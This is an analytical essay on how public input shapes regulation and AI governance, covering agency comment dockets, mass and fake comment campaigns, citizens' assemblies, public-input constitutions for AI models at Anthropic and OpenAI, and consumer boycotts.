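In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court restated that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments", a line quoted in *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners. In a 1978 dispute over licences for nuclear plants, the Court had held that a comment must "step over a threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency has to answer it. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, uses that passage to explain why agencies can treat form letters lightly. Roughly, a material comment is one that, if correct, might require the agency to change the rule. It might point out a wrong cost estimate, a cheaper alternative or a missing legal power.

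In 2024, one such objection led the Supreme Court to suspend a major air-pollution plan. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had calculated emission limits for 23 states together, and commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Court ruled five to four that the agency had probably failed to answer properly.

A million identical letters against the same plan would have raised at most one point, and the agency could have answered it in one paragraph. If the letters only stated a preference, the agency would have had little to answer, because the law requires it to decide on the facts and the statute rather than by majority. Cultural Heritage Partners advises that mass form letters generally play no part in later litigation. Agencies know this, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how, in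 large dockets, they give priority to sophisticated commenters whose objections threaten a lawsuit.

Agencies must respond to significant comments, but they can reject them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. The study found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

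A request for information creates a much weaker obligation. An agency or White House office issues one when it wants views before proposing anything. It does not have to respond to the comments, and because no rule follows directly, commenters usually have nothing to challenge in court. The Trump administration used this procedure to consult the public on its AI Action Plan in 2025.

### Do mass comments change rules?

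Balla and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure whether mass comment campaigns influence rules. They studied the EPA because it labels mass campaigns in its dockets. They collected 1,049 campaigns aimed at 22 rules between 2012 and 2017, and compared them with a sample of more detailed comments on the same rules. The agency acknowledged most campaigns, but cited them at a lower rate than other comments. The final rules seldom contained the changes sought in the detailed comments, and even less often those sought by the campaigns.

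The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord objects to this comparison in *Policy Influence*, a chapter on public pressure campaigns. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, may send an agency a long comment from its lawyers and thousands of form letters from its members. Both support the same demand, but only the lawyers' comment explains it in detail, so the agency will cite that comment even if the letters made it more willing to listen. Judge-Lord would instead compare what the lawyers achieve with and without form letters. The 1,049 campaigns also average nearly 50 per rule, and many of their sponsors were allies with the same demands, so the campaigns are far from independent observations.

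Judge-Lord therefore studied coalitions as units. The sample, drawn from rules proposed between 2005 and 2020, contained 31 rules that attracted a mass campaign and 45 on which the same organisations had commented without one. Research assistants scored how far each coalition got what it asked for, from −2 for a complete defeat to 2 for a nearly complete success.

Campaigns made little visible difference on this measure either. Fifteen environmental groups gathered about 944,000 comments in support of the 2015 Waters of the United States rule, which extended federal protection of wetlands and streams, and their coalition scored 1. A coalition of three groups got the same score on an air-pollution rule without form letters. Across the whole sample, the estimated effect of a campaign varied between statistical models and was often negative for public-interest groups. Whether a coalition supported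 the agency's proposal was a much better predictor of its score, with support adding about 1.5 points.

The negative estimates don't mean that campaigns backfire. Public-interest groups often run campaigns they expect to lose to attract members and donors, and agencies may soften a proposal in advance if they expect a protest. Either practice would hide some of the campaigns' influence. Still, a large and dependable effect should have shown up in at least one of these studies.

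Campaigns may instead work through Congress. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission told Judge-Lord that thousands of supportive comments on the national Do Not Call list had "scared off" the members of Congress the telemarketing industry was relying on. More generally, rules with more mass comments also drew more comments from legislators. In the dissertation's *Conclusion*, Judge-Lord calls allies in Congress the only clear predictor of success that a coalition can control, but warns that legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

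The chapter's figures support neither claim very well. In the relevant model, each additional legislator on a coalition's side is associated with a gain of 0.008 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another model, public-interest coalitions appear to attract more legislators than business coalitions, after controlling for coalition size and other differences. Kinnard (2026) also found limits to legislators' influence in a study of their comments on Securities and Exchange Commission proposals. The commission responded no more to committee chairs than to other members, but it responded more to well-written comments than to poor ones.

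Businesses have done better, at least on obscure rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their effect grew with the share of comments that came from business. Judge-Lord found no such advantage in the more contentious sample. These results are compatible if companies do best when hardly anyone else comments, as is the case for most rules. According to Judge-Lord's *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?*, 100 organisations mobilised over 80 per cent of all public comments, concentrating on a small share of policies.

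Agencies do rewrite their drafts. Leahey shows this in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* by counting individual commands instead of whole documents. But many of the changes commenters win are modest. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies made a change on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules. They agreed to more than half of the requests to clarify wording but a much smaller share of requests to change the policy.

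### The organic food standard

Mass comments had their clearest success on genetic engineering. A 1990 law told the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to set a national standard for food sold as organic. In December 1997 the department published a draft that left open whether organic producers could use genetically engineered crops, irradiation to kill germs, and sewage sludge as fertiliser. The Los Angeles Times' *Organic-Food Regulations Are Proposed by USDA* reported that organic farmers had opposed all three at hearings for six years. The Clinton administration had publicly favoured all three.

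The department received 275,603 comments, more than on any earlier proposal. In May 1998 Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman announced that the revised standard would exclude the three practices. He called them safe but said they did not meet consumers' expectations of organic food, "as the comments made clear" (Supermarket News, *Organic food industry claims victory labeling standard*). USDA's new draft, *National Organic Program*, issued in March 2000, attributed each ban to "overwhelming public opposition" and added that there was no scientific evidence of unacceptable risk. The final rule of December 2000 kept the bans, which were still in force a quarter of a century later.

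An agency's own account of its reasons can be self-serving, and at least three other explanations deserve attention.

The National Organic Standards Board, a citizen panel that Congress created to advise the department, had already rejected all three practices, as Consumers Union noted in its comment on the draft. The revised rule closely followed the board's advice. But the department had ignored most of that advice when it wrote the first draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USDA Organic Rules May Be Slow in Coming*. The advice therefore does not explain why the department changed its mind in 1998, though it probably made it easier for the department to give way, because it gave the protesters a ready alternative to demand.

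Pressure from Congress is a stronger candidate. A paper from the White House Domestic Policy Council records that 47 members of the House and 31 senators had signed letters of concern to Glickman, and that several leading newspapers had criticised the draft. The letters were partly the campaign's work, as the Sustainable Farming Connection's *Final push for organic rule comments* (1998) told supporters to make sure their representatives signed. Some legislators would no doubt have objected anyway, but this looks like the indirect route Judge-Lord describes.

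The organic industry also wanted the bans, since its customers paid extra for food produced without these methods. Before the comment period closed, Glickman said the new rules would probably "not be rules the industry will fight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Organic Food Standards May Toughen*. Supermarket News attributed most of the comments to the industry, although other reporters described a grassroots protest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Public Groundswell Sways Organic Guidelines* reported that the biotechnology company Monsanto had asked the department to delay the rule for at least three years. But conventional farming had little to lose, because organic food made up only about 1 per cent of American production and farmers could still use all three methods for everything else.

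The comments therefore probably did change the decision, but conditions were unusually favourable. The protesters had the affected industry on their side and were asking for something that would do their opponents little harm. The law also helped. The organic rule is a marketing standard, so the department could properly consider what consumers expect from the word "organic". If it had been deciding whether genetically engineered crops were safe to grow, 275,603 statements of opposition would have given it almost no useful information.

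### Net neutrality from 2014 to 2025

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging for priority. After a court struck down most of its earlier rules, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in May 2014 to let providers sell faster delivery in some circumstances. Many of the groups that had fought SOPA and PIPA organised against the plan, and the comedian John Oliver urged television viewers to write in. The FCC received nearly four million comments. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, analysed about 800,000 of the first-round comments and found that fewer than 1 per cent clearly opposed net neutrality.

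In February 2015 the FCC banned paid fast lanes and placed broadband under the stricter law that governs telephone companies. Balla and colleagues cite other researchers who concluded that the commission gave in to the campaigns. But the commission's chairman was still considering a weaker compromise in November 2014, when President Obama publicly asked for the stricter rules. Technology companies also wanted them, and the earlier court defeat had shown that the weaker legal basis might fail again. Obama mentioned the nearly four million comments when he asked for the rules, so they may have mattered most by persuading him that the cause was popular.

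The victory lasted less than three years. In 2017, a new chairman appointed by President Trump proposed to repeal the rules, and the docket received about 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that about 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments in the names of real people, most of whom had never agreed to send one. The marketing firms hired for the campaign had made up the consent, and investigators found no proof that the broadband companies knew. Another 9.3 million comments supported net neutrality under invented names, and a 19-year-old student had generated 7.7 million of those with a computer program.

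The docket did contain some genuine opinion. Ryan Singel, a Stanford researcher, isolated about 800,000 comments that were not copies of others and found that 99.7 per cent opposed repeal. The FCC still voted three to two to repeal the rules in December 2017. Its chairman had said that the substance of the comments mattered more than their number, which was legally correct.

In 2019 a federal court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but ordered the agency to reconsider three issues that it had handled badly. One was public safety, which officials in Santa Clara County, California, had raised in their comments because emergency services rely on broadband. By raising a substantive issue, a few local officials had obtained a reconsideration that millions of other commenters had not. The FCC gave a fuller answer in 2020 but left the repeal in place.

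The FCC restored the net neutrality rules in April 2024, under President Biden. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the statute did not let the FCC regulate broadband in this way. The court relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Public comments cannot give an agency a power that a court says it lacks. The campaigners made longer-lasting gains in state legislatures, especially California's, whose net neutrality law survived the industry's lawsuits.

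### What cheap AI writing does to the signal

Investigators could identify many of the fake comments from 2017 because they repeated the same phrases. Language models avoid this repetition. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments for a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all those submitted. Volunteers who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Researchers now routinely generate such comments for testing. *DOCKET* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models comment on 558 federal dockets as seven kinds of commenter, including a company, a labour union and a private individual.

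This undermines the usual ways of reading a docket. Judge-Lord identified form letters by looking for ten-word phrases shared by at least 100 comments, and a campaign can now easily avoid such repetition. The number of comments was already weak evidence of public opinion. A letter in someone's own words was better evidence because it took effort, but an official can no longer assume that it did. Checking identities would expose invented people and most impersonation, but it would not show how much the sender cares.

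Help with writing does not make a comment illegitimate. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, argues that officials should not dismiss people for using a group's suggested wording, since companies pay professionals to write theirs. The same reasoning applies to someone who uses a chatbot to express their own view. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies themselves offer AI tools to explain a draft rule and help people frame their concerns in terms the agency must address.

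If that worked, ordinary citizens could raise material objections without hiring a lawyer, which would help them far more than sending more form letters. But companies would have the same tools and better data about their own products. They could also delay a rule they disliked by sending the agency hundreds of plausible objections, because the agency's duty to answer a comment depends on the comment's content, not on who wrote it.

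### The consultation on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The office received 10,068 submissions, according to The Living Library's description of an Institute for Progress database. The plan, published on 23 July, is advisory, but the president signed three binding executive orders with it.

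*AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separates 755 submissions by organisations from more than 9,000 by individuals. Nearly all the individuals were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work. Organisations raised a wider range of issues, some of which reappeared in the plan.

| Request | Main supporters | Treatment in the plan |
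|---|---|---|
| Protection for copyrighted work used in training | Nearly all individuals, many organisations | Not mentioned |
| A federal privacy law | Many organisations | Not included |
| Guardrails on high-risk uses | Many organisations | No general rules; some work on standards and testing |
| More energy and infrastructure for data centres | Many organisations | Included, with faster permits than commenters had suggested |
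| AI education and retraining | Universities, Amazon, Google and others | Included |
| Cooperation between government and industry | Most organisations | Included |

The written plan did not give industry everything it asked for either. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws and for a clear right to train on copyrighted material. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some kinds of funding, which fell well short of overriding those rules. It left out copyright, though President Trump supported the companies' position in a speech at the launch. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka found broad support for light regulation in the private sector, but also considerable disagreement among companies.

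Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Whose Voice Counts?*. They used software to identify the main topics in the submissions and compared them with those in the plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups focused more on how to develop it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's interest in security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

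The match does not prove that companies' submissions shaped the plan. In January 2025, before asking for comments, Trump signed an order making American dominance in AI the goal, and the administration would probably have written much of the same plan without any submissions. IAPP also found priorities in the plan that few commenters had raised, such as opposition to "woke AI". The consultation does show that more than 9,000 people, most of them making the same complaint, could not get even a written refusal. With a proposed rule, the agency would have had to address the copyright question if it was relevant to the decision.

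Such imbalances are common in consultations on AI. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares three countries and concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens. In Australia, individuals were the largest group of submitters but sent only 161 submissions, 36 per cent of the total.

Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical evidence. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal AI dockets and analysed the 2,664 that were long and original enough, which excluded more than 8,000 short comments by individuals. In comments of equal length, universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and individuals cited the fewest. The researchers note that companies have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying and testimony to Congress, so they may not need to make their best case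 in a public docket.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking has hardly been used to regulate frontier AI. The closest case was a September 2024 Commerce Department proposal to make companies report quarterly on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and on very large computing clusters. The rule would have required only disclosure, and it was not final when Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

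A new federal law could change this. For example, the agency that Sanders and Casar's ban bill would create would normally have to put its safety rules out for public comment. Citizens would have a docket, a deadline and a right to sue if the agency ignored a material objection. They would still have to come up with such an objection, and developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do.

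## Citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences

Organisers of a citizens' assembly recruit by lottery. They bring together a few dozen or a few hundred people who roughly resemble the population, give them several days of evidence and discussion, and ask them for recommendations. Public comments, by contrast, come from whoever chooses to write, and few of those people have the time or the documents to argue with an agency on technical points. Political scientists call recruitment by lottery sortition, and they call the resulting group a deliberative mini-public. The Danish consensus conference, which dates from 1987, is a smaller version in which about fifteen people question experts in public. More than 1,000 deliberative assemblies have taken place worldwide, according to *New Paper*, an announcement by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes them.

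### How an assembly works

In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva ran a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The assembly shows the procedure well because the organisers published each step in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026).

The organisers sent a survey about AI to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office and asked who would spend four days on the subject. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and available. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, weighting the draw so that the group would be close to the population in age, sex, education and political leaning. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal to use assemblies for decisions about personal data, describes this two-stage lottery as the usual method.

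Weighting can only correct for what the organisers measure. About 49 per cent of the Swiss volunteers had a degree, compared with 37.5 per cent of the final group. But only about one in forty people invited had volunteered, and adjusting for age or education does not make those volunteers typical in how much they care about AI.

Members spent most of the first weekend hearing evidence. A professor from the centre explained AI, and they questioned other experts and met two members of the Swiss parliament. They worked in small groups under rules they had agreed themselves, including balanced speaking time. By the end of the weekend they had sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend they reduced these to five issues, set objectives and drafted proposals. They settled the final wording together and voted where they could not agree.

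The last step is a reply from whoever has the power to act. Some governments promise in advance to answer every recommendation, but the answer may be a refusal. The Swiss report mentions no such promise.

An assembly is better than a poll or a petition at producing considered judgements. Unlike poll respondents, the Swiss members had to choose between goals and defend their choices to people who disagreed. But an assembly's recommendations are rarely binding, and the convenor usually sets the question, so members may be unable to challenge the choice of subject.

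### What governments did with the results

The Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, and the board held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The board chose the topic, but the lay panel had unusual control over the rest. It spent two preparatory weekends deciding what to ask and helped choose the experts who would answer. After hearing them in public, the panel wrote its own conclusions and presented them to politicians and the press.

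Parliament then left genetically engineered animals out of its first biotechnology research programme, in line with the panel's conclusions. After a 1989 panel opposed food irradiation, parliament decided to allow it only for dried spices.

The panels may not have changed these decisions, because Danish politics already favored their positions. Denmark had passed one of the world's first gene technology laws in 1986, and an opposition majority in parliament was regularly forcing stricter environmental rules on a minority government. The panels gave those politicians public support for what many of them were already inclined to do. The arrangement also depended on a single institution, the board, whose funding the government withdrew in 2011. Its successor is a foundation that works for outside clients.

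In 2003 the British government funded *GM Nation?*, a larger and looser debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or send in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people sent one. Just over half of them never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Because these people had selected themselves, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the wider public to discuss the subject in small groups. This group was less hostile at first but became more doubtful as its members learned more.

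In March 2004 the government accepted one GM maize in principle but opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape as farmers had in trials. This matched the trial results, in which weeds and insects had fared better with the GM maize than with conventional maize, but worse with the other two GM crops. Most participants in the debate, however, had objected to all GM crops. Three weeks later Bayer withdrew the maize, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic. British supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, which gave farmers less reason to plant it. The debate may have made ministers stricter about the conditions, but the trials and the market mostly explain why the participants got the outcome they wanted.

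Taiwan went from deliberation to legislation within months. In early 2024, scammers there were using AI-generated videos of well-known people in online advertisements. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do. According to Audrey Tang, then digital minister, it then chose 447 people who matched the population in occupation, gender, location and other respects. They met online in groups of ten. Tang explained in another talk that AI only facilitated, and that participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further.

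Participants favoured making platforms verify their advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. In July 2024 the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which does both.

Few assemblies have been followed by a law so quickly, but the best-known accounts of this success come from Tang, who was responsible for the exercise. Taiwan had already changed its securities law in 2023 to make platforms police investment advertisements, and few politicians wanted to appear soft on fraud, so the government would probably have passed some such law anyway. The assembly may have had more effect on the law's contents, because broad public agreement on liability made it harder for the platforms to oppose it.

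Canada's assemblies on online expression had less success. Their recommendations included a regulator for digital services and an ombudsperson's office, according to *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a series of essays on citizen participation. A government bill in 2024 proposed similar bodies, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### The French climate convention

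The best-documented test of whether a government will adopt an assembly's proposals comes from French climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly selected people in October 2019, after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. He asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020, and Macron rejected three within days, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

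Ministers and journalists disagreed about how many of the assembly's proposals France adopted. Ministers claimed in 2021 that more than 100 were in force or under way, at least in part. The environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about 10 per cent unchanged, weakened more than a third and rejected the rest. The assembly's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

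The proposal on domestic flights helps to explain the gap, because a minister can count it as adopted while a critic can count it as gutted. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a handful of routes.

Even on Reporterre's count, about fifteen proposals survived intact, which is more than most petitions or comment campaigns achieve. Some of them were probably government plans already. The members were at a disadvantage because they went home in 2020, while airlines, carmakers and advertisers could keep lobbying ministries and parliament for another year. A promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers could not agree on the wording.

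### The citizenwashing critique

The French government weakened proposals after it received them. Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that organisers can also shape what members propose. They use "citizenwashing" to describe exercises that give an illusion of public involvement while steering people towards existing policy. Their evidence comes from two panels that they observed from start to finish. The European Commission ran one in 2023 for 150 EU citizens on virtual worlds, including the metaverse. Belgium ran the other in 2024 for 60 of its citizens on AI, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU.

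The Commission asked its panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", but did not ask whether anyone should develop them at all. Members toured nine stands run mostly by creative agencies, consultants and technology providers. The organisers later showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without critical comment. Experts answered members' questions only at the end of the first weekend, alongside joke answers from an improvisational theatre group. In the final working session, one member was still asking what the metaverse was. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies, while more than a quarter concerned research, innovation and the labour market.

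The Belgian panel met after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Its organisers gave members no initial briefing on AI, but gave them a list of films and books that included works by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. A moderator cut off a member who asked why a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel. The organisers thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. This change is the most damaging detail because it suggests the organisers had a view of what members ought to conclude.

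The observations are specific and make a good case that organisers steered the panels. It is harder to show that the steering changed the results, because Petit and Oleart had no comparison group that heard different experts, and many Europeans may want public investment and competitive technology companies without prompting. In Belgium they could observe only the French-speaking working groups and the joint sessions. They accept that a panel's agreement with official policy is not a problem in itself, but they object that technology companies had lobbied heavily over this policy, so the panels gave it undeserved public approval.

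The French convention is the best evidence defenders of assemblies have that an officially convened assembly can still make bold proposals. The president chose its question, and Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran both technology panels, also organised the convention. Its members still produced proposals that the government spent a year diluting. An Irish assembly also went further on abortion than many politicians expected, and voters then repealed the constitutional ban in 2018. The French members were harder to manage because they had seven weekends, lawyers to help with drafting and constant press coverage.

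Defenders can also change the design of assemblies by letting members choose the issues, as they did in Switzerland, and by having an independent committee pick the experts and publish their interests. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made assemblies a permanent part of city government, according to *From Clicks to Consensus*. Paris's assembly helped draft a bill on homelessness that the city council adopted in 2024. Petit and Oleart, who say they do not reject deliberation as a whole, want assemblies to have closer ties to parties, unions and campaign groups, which can keep pressing for the recommendations after the members go home.

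Petit and Oleart quote an objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont that better design would not answer: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." If an assembly's decisions were binding, everyone else would have to defer to people they had not elected and whose discussions they had not heard. This is a good argument for leaving the final decision to a parliament or a referendum, but a weaker one against requiring officials to reply in public. The Commission could require such replies for its own panels without giving up any power. It has since held another panel, on democratic resilience, and welcomed the recommendations (European Commission, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*).

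### Assemblies on AI

The Swiss members' 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and an independent body to audit AI against ethical criteria. Their preamble says that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and calls for limits on its power to make decisions on its own. Yet none of the proposals would restrict the training or release of a frontier model, and Switzerland could do little about models built in the United States or China anyway.

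One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. EPFL had organised the assembly, helped to fund it and provided its main lecturer. On average, members also left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. This does not prove that EPFL steered them. In the earlier survey, 57 per cent of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. An organiser trying to please the industry would also have been unlikely to suggest taxing it. But the result would have been easier to trust if the host had no stake in research funding.

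The EPFL AI Center describes the proposals as a basis for further academic and political debate. Its February 2026 report records no official response. In 2025 the Swiss government promised to put draft AI legislation out for consultation by the end of 2026, which would be an obvious occasion to respond.

Elsewhere, most activity has been calls for assemblies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the UK government set up a properly resourced standing assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day event in March 2026 for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. These were mostly stakeholders rather than a random sample, so the recommendation is not evidence that the general public wants an assembly. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an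 urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* shows that a petition for a British assembly on AI with binding recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. It needed 10,000 for a government reply.

Ireland is more likely to hold a national assembly on AI because its governments have often used citizens' assemblies. A parliamentary committee recommended one in its first interim report, summarised in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, and again in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, who belongs to one of the governing parties, urged the government to set one up.

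The most ambitious proposal is for an assembly to help companies and governments pace frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) responds to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had both said that month that they wanted to pace development. It argues that companies and governments keep racing because each doubts that the others would hold back. If so, they need assurance more than a world authority to compel them. Independent evaluators could check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom that company has engaged. The proposed assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both companies and governments, so that it could help provide credible assurance.

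Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to stake its security on a lay panel's word, and the panel would depend on the same evaluators for its facts. Assemblies seem better suited to a more modest role. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that they judge how much risk a society should accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. An assembly could therefore say what level of risk would justify stopping a training run, but a government would still have to turn its answer into law.

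### Public input run by AI companies

A company can put public input into its models without going through a legislature. In 2023 Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. At the time, Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. The model compared possible answers against the principles and learned to prefer those that fitted them better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers replaced that list with one from the public.

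The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

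The researchers then had to decide which statements were popular enough. A simple majority would have let a large group outvote a small one, so they used software to group participants by voting pattern, and it found two groups. They estimated the share of each group that would agree with each statement and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72, just below the eventual cut-off of 0.723. They reached that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

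"Collective Constitutional AI" compared a model trained on a constitution written with public input with one trained on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. This shows that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable.

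However, both were research models. The clearest effect on a product came in March 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for Claude 3. Participants had voted on an average of 34 statements each, with no evidence sessions or discussion, so the exercise was closer to a structured poll than to an assembly. The researchers also decided which statements were relevant, excluding, for example, one that said AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so.

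*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's version, which concerned its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. That figure is slightly inflated, since the model had already been trained on human preference data and OpenAI had selected the prompts. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

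Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to adopt. OpenAI agreed to clarify that models may write political content for a general audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It refused to allow more content tailored to particular political audiences, though many participants wanted it, and put off a decision on erotica for adults. The refusal is defensible because participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider how mass-produced political persuasion might affect an election. An assembly could have heard evidence on that question. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final changes reflected their views, and it says it is less likely to adopt public input on its highest-level rules.

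Meta has come closer to real deliberation. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual reality products, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Meta later held two smaller forums on generative AI.

These exercises can change a model's behaviour faster than any law, but companies have used them only to ask how a model should answer its users, not whether to train a more powerful one, how to test it or when to release it. Companies also decide whether to consult the public at all. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on an earlier programme, notes that Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution for Claude with a small internal team, some outside experts and input from the model. The previous year, Anthropic had interviewed nearly 81,000 users about their hopes for AI, but did not ask the public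 what the constitution should contain.

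## Consumer boycotts

A consumer boycott is an organised refusal to buy a company's products, meant to make the company change what it does. Customers can start one without waiting for the company to consult them. But the company has no duty to answer and nobody can force it to comply, so boycotters have influence only if it fears the consequences of ignoring them.

### Lost sales and damaged reputations

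A boycott can reduce a company's revenue if enough customers leave. Press coverage of the boycott can also damage the company's reputation, which can worry investors, staff and business partners even if sales hold up.

Sales usually hold up after bad news about a company's environmental, social or governance (ESG) record. In *Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?*, Dube, Lee and Wang used data on store visits and card payments for more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020, and found that shoppers hardly reacted on average. Visits fell modestly in the counties where people cared most about such issues and recovered within six weeks, while visits rose in the counties where people cared least.

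A boycott can briefly raise the target's sales when the public is divided. In July 2020 the head of the food company Goya praised President Trump. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters urged people to buy more. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) describes a study of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products. Sales rose 22 per cent over two weeks, but the increase was gone after three weeks.

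Some researchers do find losses. According to Knowledge at Wharton, sales of French wine in the United States fell 13 per cent during a 2003 boycott over France's opposition to the invasion of Iraq. Drinkers could easily choose another wine. Research summarised by the University of Chicago Booth School of Business found that sales of a company's products were still declining six months after a scandal. This result differs from that of Dube and colleagues, perhaps because picking another brand from the same shelf takes less effort than changing shops.

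Boycott targets give in fairly often. The psychologist Monroe Friedman examined 90 American boycotts from 1970 to 1980 and counted 24 as wholly or partly successful. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 listed companies in the sample, 53 (37 per cent) conceded, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy press coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

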